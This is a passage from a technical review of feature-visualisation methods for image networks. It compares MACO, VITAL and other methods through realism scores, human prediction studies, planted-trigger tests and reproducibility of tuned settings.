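s(x) = (log q(x) − log p(x) + log Z) / β

where p describes natural images and Z is a constant. Anyone who knew p and q exactly could therefore work out the activation for every natural image, up to a constant that the average activation would supply. The theorems do not cover this case.

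But users see only samples from q. Suppose a feature responds equally strongly to tennis balls, which appear in one photograph in 1,000, and to a rarer subject that appears in one in 10,000. Sampling from q preserves the ten-to-one ratio. If practically every sample shows one or the other, a set of four samples includes the rarer subject only about 32% of the time (1 − (10/11)⁴). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gave its raters four images per feature. Drawing more samples would raise that chance, but repeating a search that always reaches the same maximum would not.

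### A check on an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network, even an adversarially trained one, can completely change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered Inception-V1.

The researchers used class outputs because it is clear what these should respond to. If a visualisation of the "cat" output captures what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. At every layer, they ranked the activations by size and computed Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of images, which is 1 if the activations have the same order for both images and 0 if the orders are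 unrelated. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

They then rescaled the correlations:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with one another, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the visualisation as it would another photograph of the class, while a score of 0 means the visualisation is no more similar to those photographs than a photograph of a different class is.

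The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third, as one would expect when the search directly drives the class output at the end of the network. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The evidence is strongest for the middle and later layers. In some layers, photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes, so the score's denominator is small and the score is sensitive to noise. The researchers left out layers where the difference was below 0.01, but a difference just above that is still small. They also accept that a visualisation may have different low-level features from a photograph. Low scores are harder to explain this way in layers that respond to parts of objects.

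One reviewer asked whether the visualisations fail simply because they are unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out a mild difference in subject matter as the cause but, as they acknowledge, not the much larger difference between a photograph and any synthetic picture. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be a closer test of that larger difference.

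The check also covers only one kind of visualisation. The researchers used Lucent, normally with its default of 512 steps. For one figure elsewhere in the paper, they chose 6, 32 or 512 steps by which image looked best, and they say there is no principled way to choose. Different settings might have changed the score.

*Feature Accentuation* provides evidence that some settings can make the maximum informative. It applied a similar check to Inception-V1, using images that started from a photograph and were penalised for moving away from it. Ordinary visualisations again did badly. The new images followed paths similar to those of natural images of the class, and on average they were closer to natural images than natural images were to one another. When the penalty's weight, λ, was set to zero, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations, so both the penalty and its strength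 affected the outcome.

This result is less impressive than it seems, because the penalty keeps an early layer's activations close to those of a photograph, and the check tests for similar activations. A very large λ would return the original photograph, which passes automatically. The method of Görgün and colleagues should have a similar advantage, because it matches activation statistics to those of real images. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. If a unit detects grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass can pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

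*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) studies an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The method starts from a white canvas and adds sparse changes until the encoder gives the image a high similarity to a chosen target, though the result doesn't look like the target to a person. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. They infer that the encoder can also produce the same response in two distinct ways. The evidence is modest, because a blend of two photographs might produce a drop too, and the method makes no attempt to keep its images natural.

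Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. They also advise running their check on every new method and always combining visualisations with other evidence, such as dataset examples. On their conference poster, they describe the best use of feature visualisation as generating hypotheses. For lasting guarantees, they suggest either moving away from activation maximisation or building networks with a simpler structure, such as more linear ones.

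### Regularisation as an interpretation

An older objection, from the humanities, doesn't depend on what can be inferred from a maximum. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that a feature visualisation has already been interpreted before anyone looks at it. A regulariser makes the picture readable by expressing the network's internal state in terms of natural images. That state may not correspond to anything people have words or pictures for, in which case the regulariser substitutes something that does.

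One of Offert's examples is a project by Gabriel Goh, who used a generator network to visualise a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery, although the absence of pornography doesn't imply a landscape. Goh explained that the training data had probably included such scenes as negative examples. Offert is concerned that a definition by exclusion had turned into a specific and subjective positive image. The case suggests that visualisation can expose this kind of bias, although the generator may also have contributed to the scenery.

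Offert recommends showing many images instead of one, but doesn't claim that this solves the problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* makes much the same criticism of regularised optima in probabilistic terms, arguing that the image mixes the meaning of the unit with the preferences built into the penalty.

In *Perceptual bias and technical metapictures*, Offert and Bell (2021) distinguish two kinds of intervention. Regularisers such as total variation and jitter affect the picture's form by imposing a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. A generator also affects the picture's meaning, because it imposes recognisable objects. They conclude that the more legible a visualisation is, the less it represents the network's own way of seeing. They would treat these pictures as illustrations of a network rather than recordings of it.

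Offert and Bell still found the pictures useful. They visualised class outputs of InceptionV3, a later relative of Inception-V1, with jitter of 32 pixels and a total variation filter every 20 steps, and selected striking results by hand. The picture for "fence" seemed to include people confined behind the fence, and they found a few such scenes among the 1,300 training photographs for that class. The picture for "sunglasses" contained reflected landscapes, which they had at first mistaken for deserts, and the training photographs included many close-ups of lenses reflecting the surroundings. The visualisations gave them good leads, and they used the photographs to decide which parts of their reading to keep. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this exploratory use.

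Their claim that legibility always costs accuracy is too strong. Jitter cancels grids in the gradient, which can make a picture both clearer and more accurate about what the unit detects regardless of alignment. For an affine unit, the squared-pixel penalty recovers weights that the unregularised maximum does not show. Both settings are interpretations in Offert's sense, since each reflects a decision about what the viewer wants to know. But a researcher can state and defend that decision, which is harder to do for a penalty chosen because the pictures looked better.

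## Whether derived settings explain networks better than tuned ones

Testing whether derived settings explain networks better requires experiments, because a setting with a good theoretical justification can still produce an uninformative image. Most published comparisons measure how natural or recognisable the images are. In a few, people use the images to predict what a unit will do, which is closer to the purpose of feature visualisation. In both kinds, the competing methods usually differ in several settings at once, so a method with a derived setting can do better because of one of the other differences.

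### Scores for a measured spectrum

MACO, which fixes the Fourier magnitudes at their average in photographs, is the clearest case of a derived setting with published scores. Fel and colleagues compared it with the 2017 method and with a search over pixels. Those two methods used the same ten random transformations, while MACO used only its crop and added noise. The researchers visualised class outputs of ResNetV2 and two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and based the scores on 500 images.

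They used three scores. The plausibility score is the distance between an image and photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The FID is the Fréchet distance between the whole set of images and real photographs. The transfer score is the percentage of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class, and the table gives its average over six classifiers.

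| Score | Network | MACO | 2017 method | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | FlexiViT | 81% | 40% | – |
| | ViT | 64% | 40% | – |
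| | ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% | – |

MACO has the best score in every row, and it beat the 2017 method on each of the six classifiers for all three networks. But the size of its advantage depends on the score. On ResNetV2, it lowered the FID by only 2% while more than doubling the transfer score. Of MACO's images, those of ResNetV2 are the least realistic by FID but have the highest transfer score, so the two scores measure different things. A high transfer score also doesn't mean that people would recognise the images, since adversarial patterns transfer too.

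### How much of the gain comes from the spectrum

Fel and colleagues then removed parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. One part, the transparency mask, hides areas of the image that the search barely changed. The plausibility scores in this experiment are on a different scale from those above.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
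| Complete MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Without the mask or crop | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Without the mask, crop or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Complete 2017 method | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without the crop and the noise, the search reaches a higher class score, which is its stated goal, but the images are less realistic by both measures.

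The two versions without transformations differ mainly in whether the magnitudes are fixed. Fixing them improves plausibility by 4% and worsens the FID by 4%, which is no clear gain. Without its crop, MACO does worse than the complete 2017 method on both measures. The hand-picked crop therefore seems to contribute more to MACO's lead than the measured spectrum does. The effects of the crop and the spectrum might still depend on each other, and Fel and colleagues did not test MACO's crop with free magnitudes.

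Görgün and colleagues came close to running that experiment when they tested VITAL, which matches activation statistics to those of real images. Their Fourier baseline kept MACO's crop, noise and learning rate but let the magnitudes vary. They gave the images of class outputs back to the network that had produced them and to CLIP, which had to pick the right name from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

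| Network | Correct according to the network itself: fixed / free magnitudes | Correct according to CLIP: fixed / free magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% / 21.3% | 12.9% / 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% / 60.1% | 7.2% / 2.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% / 15.5% | 9.3% / 4.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% / 25.3% | 3.9% / 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% / 17.0% | 17.5% / 10.3% |

With fixed magnitudes, CLIP recognised more of the images on every network, and the average rose from 5.3% to 10.2%. This is the best available evidence that the measured spectrum itself helps. However, the comparison may favour MACO, because both versions used a learning rate of 1.0, which Fel and colleagues had chosen for a search over phases. The 2017 recipe used 0.05 for complete coefficients. The gain is also small beside VITAL, whose images CLIP recognised 56% to 68% of the time.

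The percentages in the middle column are low even though the search maximised the score of the class that the network then failed to choose. ResNet50 gave MACO's image for "Maltese dog" 41% confidence as "silky terrier" and 20% as "coral reef". Some of these failures may come from maximising the raw class score, which does not hold down the scores of other classes, and have little to do with the spectrum.

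For hidden units, fixing the magnitudes gave slightly worse results. Görgün and colleagues visualised 90 units of ResNet50 and compared each unit's response to the synthetic images with its response to the 50 photographs that excited it most. On average, the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 31% of comparisons when magnitudes were free, 26% when they were fixed and 56% with VITAL. Fixing the magnitudes rules out most images, so it can easily lower the highest activation a search can reach. It is more surprising that the first two methods, which both search for a maximum, usually produced weaker responses than existing photographs did.

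### Scores that reward what a method imposes

Realism scores are circular when the method pushes images towards photographs. A program that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of the class would get almost perfect plausibility and FID scores while explaining nothing about the network.

Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because such priors force images to resemble photographs and so guarantee a better FID. They also warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. The objection to learned priors also applies to MACO, though less strongly, because its spectrum comes from ImageNet and the scores measure closeness to ImageNet.

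It applies much more strongly to VITAL, which had an FID of 59 on ResNet50, against 361 for MACO. Görgün and colleagues computed this FID from the layer just before the class outputs, which in ResNet50 holds the average of each channel in the last block. VITAL matches the sorted values of these channels to those in real images. This also matches their averages, so the FID largely measures whether the optimisation succeeded. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the FID is "aligned with our objective".

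Scoring the images with CLIP is a fairer test because VITAL does not use CLIP. But a program that returned photographs would score well on this test too. In the test on ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68% of VITAL's images and only 65% of the real photographs, probably because VITAL produces typical examples of a class and photographs include awkward ones. Producing typical examples is useful for illustration but is not evidence about what ViT-L-16 detects.

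One of VITAL's own robustness checks shows how far the picture can change while the network stays the same. VITAL normally uses 50 reference photographs of a class. The researchers contaminated this set with photographs from other classes:

| Photographs from other classes | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% | 73 |
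| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% | 87 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113 |

Görgün and colleagues correctly emphasise that the images degrade gradually and remain better than those of earlier methods. But ResNet50's weights were the same in every row, so the 19-point fall in recognition came entirely from the reference photographs. ResNet50's own classifications did not reflect this change. A high score from the network under study therefore can't show that an image's content came from that network.

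The choice between five and fifty reference photographs per class also depends on the metric used to tune VITAL. With five, the FID was 40, better than the 59 with fifty, but CLIP recognised only 58% of the images, compared with 67% with fifty.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* scores images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of picture quality that need no reference photograph. The researchers visualised 100 random features of DINOv3 with three methods: EnergyDPS, which samples from a diffusion model steered by the feature; DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt; and a baseline they call MACO. They tuned all three to reach similar activations, which is a strength of the design because no method could score better simply by exciting the feature less.

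| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP (higher is better) | NRQM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "MACO" baseline | 16.5 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS, trained on ImageNet | 16.2 | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, trained only on faces | – | 0.479 | 6.74 |

In the last row, the diffusion model trained only on faces scored higher than the MACO baseline on both measures, even though it is a bad prior for features that respond to candles or mesh. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the image shows what the feature responds to.

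### Predicting how a unit responds

A prediction test avoids the circularity because the network's activations determine the right answer. People study visualisations of a unit, then predict which of two new photographs activates it more. Misleading visualisations lead to wrong answers, even if they are beautiful.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels throughout Inception V1. In the main condition, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method. Participants then chose between two more photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range.

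In the first experiment, with ten participants, people answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images they were close to the 50% expected by chance. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied what people saw:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
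|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The tuned settings of 2017 thus produce images that carry real information about the unit, but dataset examples, which need no regulariser, learning rate or jitter, carry more. This was true for both experts and lay people. It was also true for channels that looked easy to interpret, which answers the concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

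One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how networks behave on natural images. That reply is sound for a user who wants to know how a classifier treats ordinary pictures, but less so for one looking for unusual inputs that activate a unit.

The test is also easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. The 82% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve on typical photographs. The researchers suggest that tuning the settings separately for each layer might have changed the results. They tested only one recipe, so the 10-point gap may not hold for others.

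Participants' impressions of the images were a poor guide to how well they performed. In the first experiment, participants averaged 82% with synthetic images, but their ratings of how intuitive the images were varied widely and were neutral on average. Some described the images as exhausting to understand.

Dataset examples can't show which part of a photograph matters to the unit, and this test does not expose that weakness. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) addressed this by covering part of a photograph and asking people how that would affect the unit. Synthesis should do well on this task, since its supposed advantage is that it isolates what activates the unit.

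Images from the 2017 method helped people a little, raising their accuracy from 60% (±3 percentage points) without any images to 68% (±4). But they gave no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of visualisation, either in a large online experiment or in measurements with experts.

Both studies concern settings tuned for older networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the prediction test to 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 120,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones seemed harder. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs. One possible cause of the apparent decline in interpretability is that the visualisation method works less well on newer networks, so derived settings that adapt to the network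 might help.

### The prediction test with a derived setting

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covered-photograph test. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174. Each person was in one of four groups, which saw images from the 2017 method, images from MACO with its transparency mask, images from MACO without the mask, or no visualisations. There were 57 questions, covering 19 class outputs in each of three networks. Each question showed the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and asked which version the network "favoured".

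The researchers compared the groups by the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds are hard to picture, so the last column shows what they mean for a question that 60% of people would answer correctly without help.

| Group | Log-odds above no visualisation | Correct answers, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

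Both MACO groups did significantly better than the other two. The 2017 method did not differ significantly from no visualisation, and Fel and colleagues conclude that it does not help people understand deeper models. That conclusion is stronger than their data support. The differences they report imply an estimated benefit of 0.26 in log-odds, which is about the same size as the one Zimmermann found (a rise from 60% to 68%, or 0.35 in log-odds). Both studies are compatible with a small benefit that Fel and colleagues' study was not large enough to confirm.

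MACO's advantage over the 2017 method is the strongest result in favour of a method with a derived setting, because it was measured without a realism score. Three features of the study limit what it shows about the derivation.

The units were all class outputs, such as "broccoli", "obelisk" and "cowboy boot". Someone who recognises broccoli in the image can use general knowledge to choose the version in which the broccoli is visible. The word "broccoli" might have helped as much as the image. This use of general knowledge is often impossible for a hidden unit with no name.

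The study also had no group that saw dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. MACO also differed from the 2017 method in its transformations as well as its spectrum. The crop contributed a lot to the realism scores, so it could also account for much of the improvement in this study.

A pilot study shows how sensitive such tests are to their design. Fel and colleagues first followed the earlier protocol and placed the second square where it maximised the activation. The square often landed on the background. Of the 42 people who took this version, even those in the group without visualisations were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues then moved the square to a different object or another part of the same one.

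This matters for VITAL because Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol in a study with 42 participants. The study covered four class outputs and nine hidden units of ResNet50.

| Method | Class outputs | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier, free magnitudes | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches statistics inside the network, can visualise only class outputs. The methods ranked as expected, but the margins are small. The percentages suggest that each participant answered one question per method about class outputs and three about hidden units. If so, VITAL beat MACO by three answers out of 42 on class outputs and eight out of 126 on hidden units. The hidden-unit difference is just under two standard errors if the answers were independent. Fixing the magnitudes gained one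 answer out of 42 and two out of 126, which is no evidence either way. The researchers give no result for people who saw no visualisation, and given the 83% in the pilot study, much of the success may have come from common sense.

### Ratings of clarity

Other studies ask people how clear the images are. Such studies are easier to run and produce larger differences. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three tasks:

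- They rated, from 1 to 5, how well images of class outputs matched the name of the class.
- They rated how well images of hidden units matched the photographic crops that excited those units most.
- They described an image in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close the description came to the class name.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the first two, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. On the third, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher, and even its worst 5% of results were close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

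The second task is circular in the same way as the FID, because participants compared the images with crops chosen by the same criterion as VITAL's reference patches. The third task is better, because people could not simply agree with a label, but it tests whether an image of "espresso" looks like espresso. A network might identify espresso by the saucer, and a faithful image would then show saucers and score badly.

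The researchers ran into this conflict when they added relevance scores to the images of class outputs. The image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, lost its stem and kept mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network actually uses. They left the relevance scores out of their main images of classes, which improves ratings but, by their own account, makes the images less faithful to the network.

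*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a study of the same 100 DINOv3 features. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four images at a time without being told which method produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Rater | "MACO" baseline | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
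| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| People, as the paper summarises them | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, and their descriptions of its images also agreed with one another slightly more. The size of the preference is much less certain. The first person rated EnergyDPS 0.13 points above the MACO baseline, while the third, who gave MACO the lowest score almost every time, rated it 2.55 points above. The four people's scores average 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. These averages don't match the paper's summary and reverse the order of the two weaker methods, but EnergyDPS is well ahead in both.

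The choice of unit affected the ratings nearly as much as the choice of method. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.90 for sparse autoencoder features and 2.24 for ordinary neurons. The difference is 0.66, compared with 0.81 between EnergyDPS and the MACO baseline.

It is also unclear which method the study compared with EnergyDPS. The appendix expands MACO as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that adjusts pixels instead of Fourier phases, over 1,000 steps. If the appendix is accurate, the result of 2.92 against 1.92 is not evidence for or against the measured spectrum.

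Under the scoring guide, raters judged whether the images were informative and showed a visible shared concept. They never had to predict anything about DINOv3. A diffusion model trained on photographs is very good at producing images that meet both criteria, and images of whole birds would earn full marks even if the feature detected only beaks. The study supports the claim that EnergyDPS samples are readable, but it doesn't establish whether they are more accurate than the images they outscored.

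### Planted answers

The surest way to test accuracy is to study a network whose behaviour somebody has fixed in advance. The networks that Eitel and colleagues trained to detect added squares and circles in brain scans are a small example. Casper and colleagues (2023) built a larger one in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer for each of 12 triggers, which were small patches pasted into the picture, changes to its overall style, or ordinary objects. People then tried to identify each trigger from the output of seven synthesis methods.

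None of the seven methods helped people find the triggers more than half the time, and feature visualisations based on Fourier coefficients did not clearly help. Methods designed to find adversarial features that people can recognise did better. This is a poor result for the 2017 parameterisation, whose pictures had passed the easier test of Borowski and colleagues.

For planted triggers, the advantage also shifts from dataset examples to synthesis. A trigger that appears in no ordinary photograph can't be among the photographs that excite a unit most, however large the dataset, but synthesis can in principle find it.

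For the same reason, settings that score well on realism can do badly on a test with a planted trigger. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to label a picture "goldfish" whenever it contains a faint checkerboard of single pixels. The bare search would probably find the checkerboard. MACO could not strengthen it, because it holds the finest waves at the magnitude they have in an average photograph. VITAL would draw the image towards clean photographs of goldfish, and EnergyDPS would draw it towards images that are likely under its diffusion model. All three would probably return a convincing goldfish and miss the trigger. If the trigger were a fork instead, MACO's fixed spectrum would not stop it from drawing one, and EnergyDPS's diffusion model would have been trained on pictures that include forks.

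Planted triggers are a better test of a derivation than a single success rate suggests. A setting derived from the statistics of photographs should help with triggers that resemble natural objects and hurt with those that don't. A benchmark made up only of triggers that people can name would therefore favour such settings, while one made up of pixel patterns would favour the bare search. Reporting results separately for each kind of trigger could show whether the setting fails on triggers that violate the derivation's assumptions, as it should if the derivation is sound.

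Such a test would still have to change one setting at a time. Görgün and colleagues did this when they freed MACO's magnitudes and kept its other settings, but they judged the results mostly by recognition scores, and their prediction test was too small to detect the effect. Fel and colleagues had enough participants but changed the transformations as well. A decisive experiment would combine the two designs, using hidden units and comparing fixed with free magnitudes under the same crop and noise. It would tune the learning rate separately for each version and include one group that sees dataset examples and another that sees nothing.

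## What tuned settings do to reproducibility and comparison

An experiment that changes one setting at a time is useful only if other researchers can recreate the other settings. Reproducing a feature visualisation can mean running the same code again, rebuilding the method from its description, or reaching the same conclusion about the unit. Each depends on different settings, so a study can be reproducible in one sense but not another.

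### Running the same code again

Most searches start from random noise and transform the image at random before every step, so two runs of the same program take different paths. A notebook for Lucid, the TensorFlow library that Lucent reimplements in PyTorch, shows this by visualising one channel five times. It says "every random initialization will look slightly different" but doesn't measure the difference.

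A program generates all its random draws from a number called the seed, so fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But the resulting picture may still be unusual, and only runs with other seeds can show whether it is typical.

The strength of the starting noise can determine whether the search produces a picture at all. In one example in the Lucent documentation, the search fails when the random transformations are off, and stronger noise fixes this. The documentation suggests that the optimiser sometimes can't find a better image near its starting point and leaves a plain grey one. This is probably because the layer replaces negative sums with zero. If the starting image leaves the channel at zero everywhere, the gradient is also zero and the search can't move. Lucent's default noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, while the Lucid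 notebook uses 0.5.

Software updates can also change the default settings. Lucid's tutorial specifies version 0.2.3 of the library, which fixes the defaults. However, one of the tutorial's examples adds ranges of rotation angles together in a way that works only in Python 2, which is obsolete. Following Lucent's instructions installs whatever code is in the repository that day, so the same command could later install different defaults.

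### Rebuilding the method from its description

A researcher who follows the 2017 article and one who uses Lucent may both report using the same method, but their settings differ. The transformations in the table come from the documentation of a fork of Lucent, a copy that another developer maintains. The learning rate comes from library code quoted in *Note on Feature Visualization*, a personal blog post.

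| Setting | 2017 recipe | Lucent's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 |
| Adam's learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Padding | 16 pixels | 12 pixels |
| First jitter | Up to 16 pixels | Up to 8 pixels |
| Scale factors | Five, from 0.95 to 1.05 | Eleven, from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Rotation | Whole degrees from −5 to 5 | Whole degrees from −10 to 10, with 0 more often |
| Second jitter | Up to 8 pixels | Up to 4 pixels |

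The recipe and Lucent share only the learning rate. The average squared angle, which sets the strength of the rotation penalty, is 10 in the recipe and about 30 in Lucent, so Lucent penalises dependence on an exact angle about three times as strongly. The same calculation for the scale factors also gives a ratio of about three. Lucent's jitter is half as large as the recipe's.

Even within Lucent, "default padding" can mean two things. The padding function mirrors the image unless the user chooses otherwise, but the standard list of transformations fills the border with flat grey. A user who retypes the list from memory and leaves out the fill setting will get a mirrored border.

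The size of the image changes the effect of the other settings. Lucent's default image is 128 pixels wide. Lucent pads it to 152 pixels and, after the other transformations, enlarges it to 224. If those transformations leave the width at 152, a jitter of 8 pixels becomes a shift of about 12 pixels at the network's input. The finest stripes the image can hold go from a wavelength of two pixels to about three. The small image thus acts as a mild filter on high frequencies, although people would not usually list it as a regulariser. A user who asks for a sharper image of 224 pixels removes this filter and reduces the effective jitter by a third.

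Normalisation, which converts pixel values to a network's input range, can cause a larger error. Lucent has separate conversions for standard PyTorch networks, which gives values between about −2.1 and 2.6, and for the original InceptionV1, which gives values from −117 to 138. Applying the standard conversion to the original InceptionV1 would give the network an image with less than a fiftieth of the intended contrast.

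Researchers can also easily visualise the wrong unit. Lucid's tutorial uses channel 476 of layer mixed4a, and the Lucent documentation uses channel 476 of layer inception4a. Both call the network InceptionV1 or GoogLeNet, but the two versions have different weights. The order of channels within a layer is arbitrary, so channel 476 may not detect the same thing in both.

Two recent papers show how much of this information reaches the reader. *Probing the Probes* studies concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that researchers find by training a simple classifier to separate images that contain a concept, such as a car, from images that don't. To visualise these directions in ResNet50, the paper cites a 2021 release of Lucent and reports using "the default augmentations", including rotation, scaling and cropping. The fork's list has no separate crop, though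 a program can implement jitter as a crop. A reader therefore needs the exact version of the code to know which transformations the researchers used.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) describe their settings more precisely in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. Their method, TEXTER, explains a classifier's decision in words. It finds the six neurons or sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the decision, uses MACO to make an image that excites all six, and selects the best-matching phrases from a list of about 130. They state that they ran MACO for 512 steps and took every other value from the original MACO paper. They don't explain why they doubled the published step count, but a reader can at least reproduce the change.

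### Reaching the same conclusion about a unit

Two images can look different and still support the same conclusion, but they can also lead to different conclusions even when both are correct. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' heads and to fur, and 80% of random starts produce an image of a head and 20% an image of fur. Two researchers who each run the search once will get different subjects 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who makes five images will see both subjects 67% of the time, and one who makes ten will see both 89% of the time.

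Lucent includes a diversity term that pushes images in the same batch to differ, which could reveal the second subject sooner. But the term's strength is another setting, and a very high value could force differences that have little to do with the unit.

*Probing the Probes* guards well against relying on synthetic images alone. It found that standard probes for "car" also picked up roads and vegetation, while probes trained with object outlines picked up shiny metal. This difference appeared in the synthetic images, in dataset examples, and in maps of the important parts of photographs. The last two don't depend on jitter or a learning rate, so the conclusion would probably hold under different settings.

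TEXTER's conclusions depend more heavily on its images. Yamauchi and colleagues scored each explanation by how well it matched TEXTER's own synthetic image, and TEXTER did better than an earlier method on all five networks. When they compared the explanations with the original photographs instead, the earlier method did better on all five. They argue that the synthetic image is the right standard because it isolates what drove the decision. But changing MACO's settings would then change both the explanation and the standard for judging it.

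They also ran a test that avoids this problem. They added the parts of the photograph that matched each explanation to a blank image, measuring the class score as they did so. TEXTER again did best on all five networks, though its lead over the earlier method was only 0.009 to 0.052. This is modest evidence that its explanations describe something the classifier uses. They did not report how often the words would change with a new random start or a run of 256 steps.

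In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree about the images. They visualised a vision transformer that classifies stained tissue, using Fourier coefficients and 8,192 optimisation steps, and maximised the raw class scores because this gave the most recognisable images. *Feature Visualization* reported the same preference in 2017, also from experience, so at least one tuned setting seems to work for very different networks and images.

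Gustav and colleagues had four pathologists label each real scan and synthetic image as one of nine tissue types. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75 for scans and 0.31 for synthetic images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them would agree on about 78% of scans and 39% of synthetic images.

The researchers warn that such images depend on "optimization hyperparameters" as well as on the network, and they leave tests with other starting images and settings to future work. They made several independent images per class, which helps, but all the images came from one trained model. They promise to publish the code to ensure "full reproducibility". With the code, others could repeat the run, but they would not learn whether pathologists would reach the same conclusions from images made with other settings.

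Gustav and colleagues also made activation atlases, grids of images that each reconstruct the average activations of a group of similar scans. The atlases were harder to read for tissue types that experts found hard to distinguish on real scans. One of their main conclusions is that this ambiguity comes from the tissue and not from the visualisation. But settings that suppress fine detail would most obscure the differences between types that differ only in fine detail, and these types are often the hardest to distinguish on scans too. Remaking the atlases with different settings could separate the two explanations.

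### A tuned method against a default baseline

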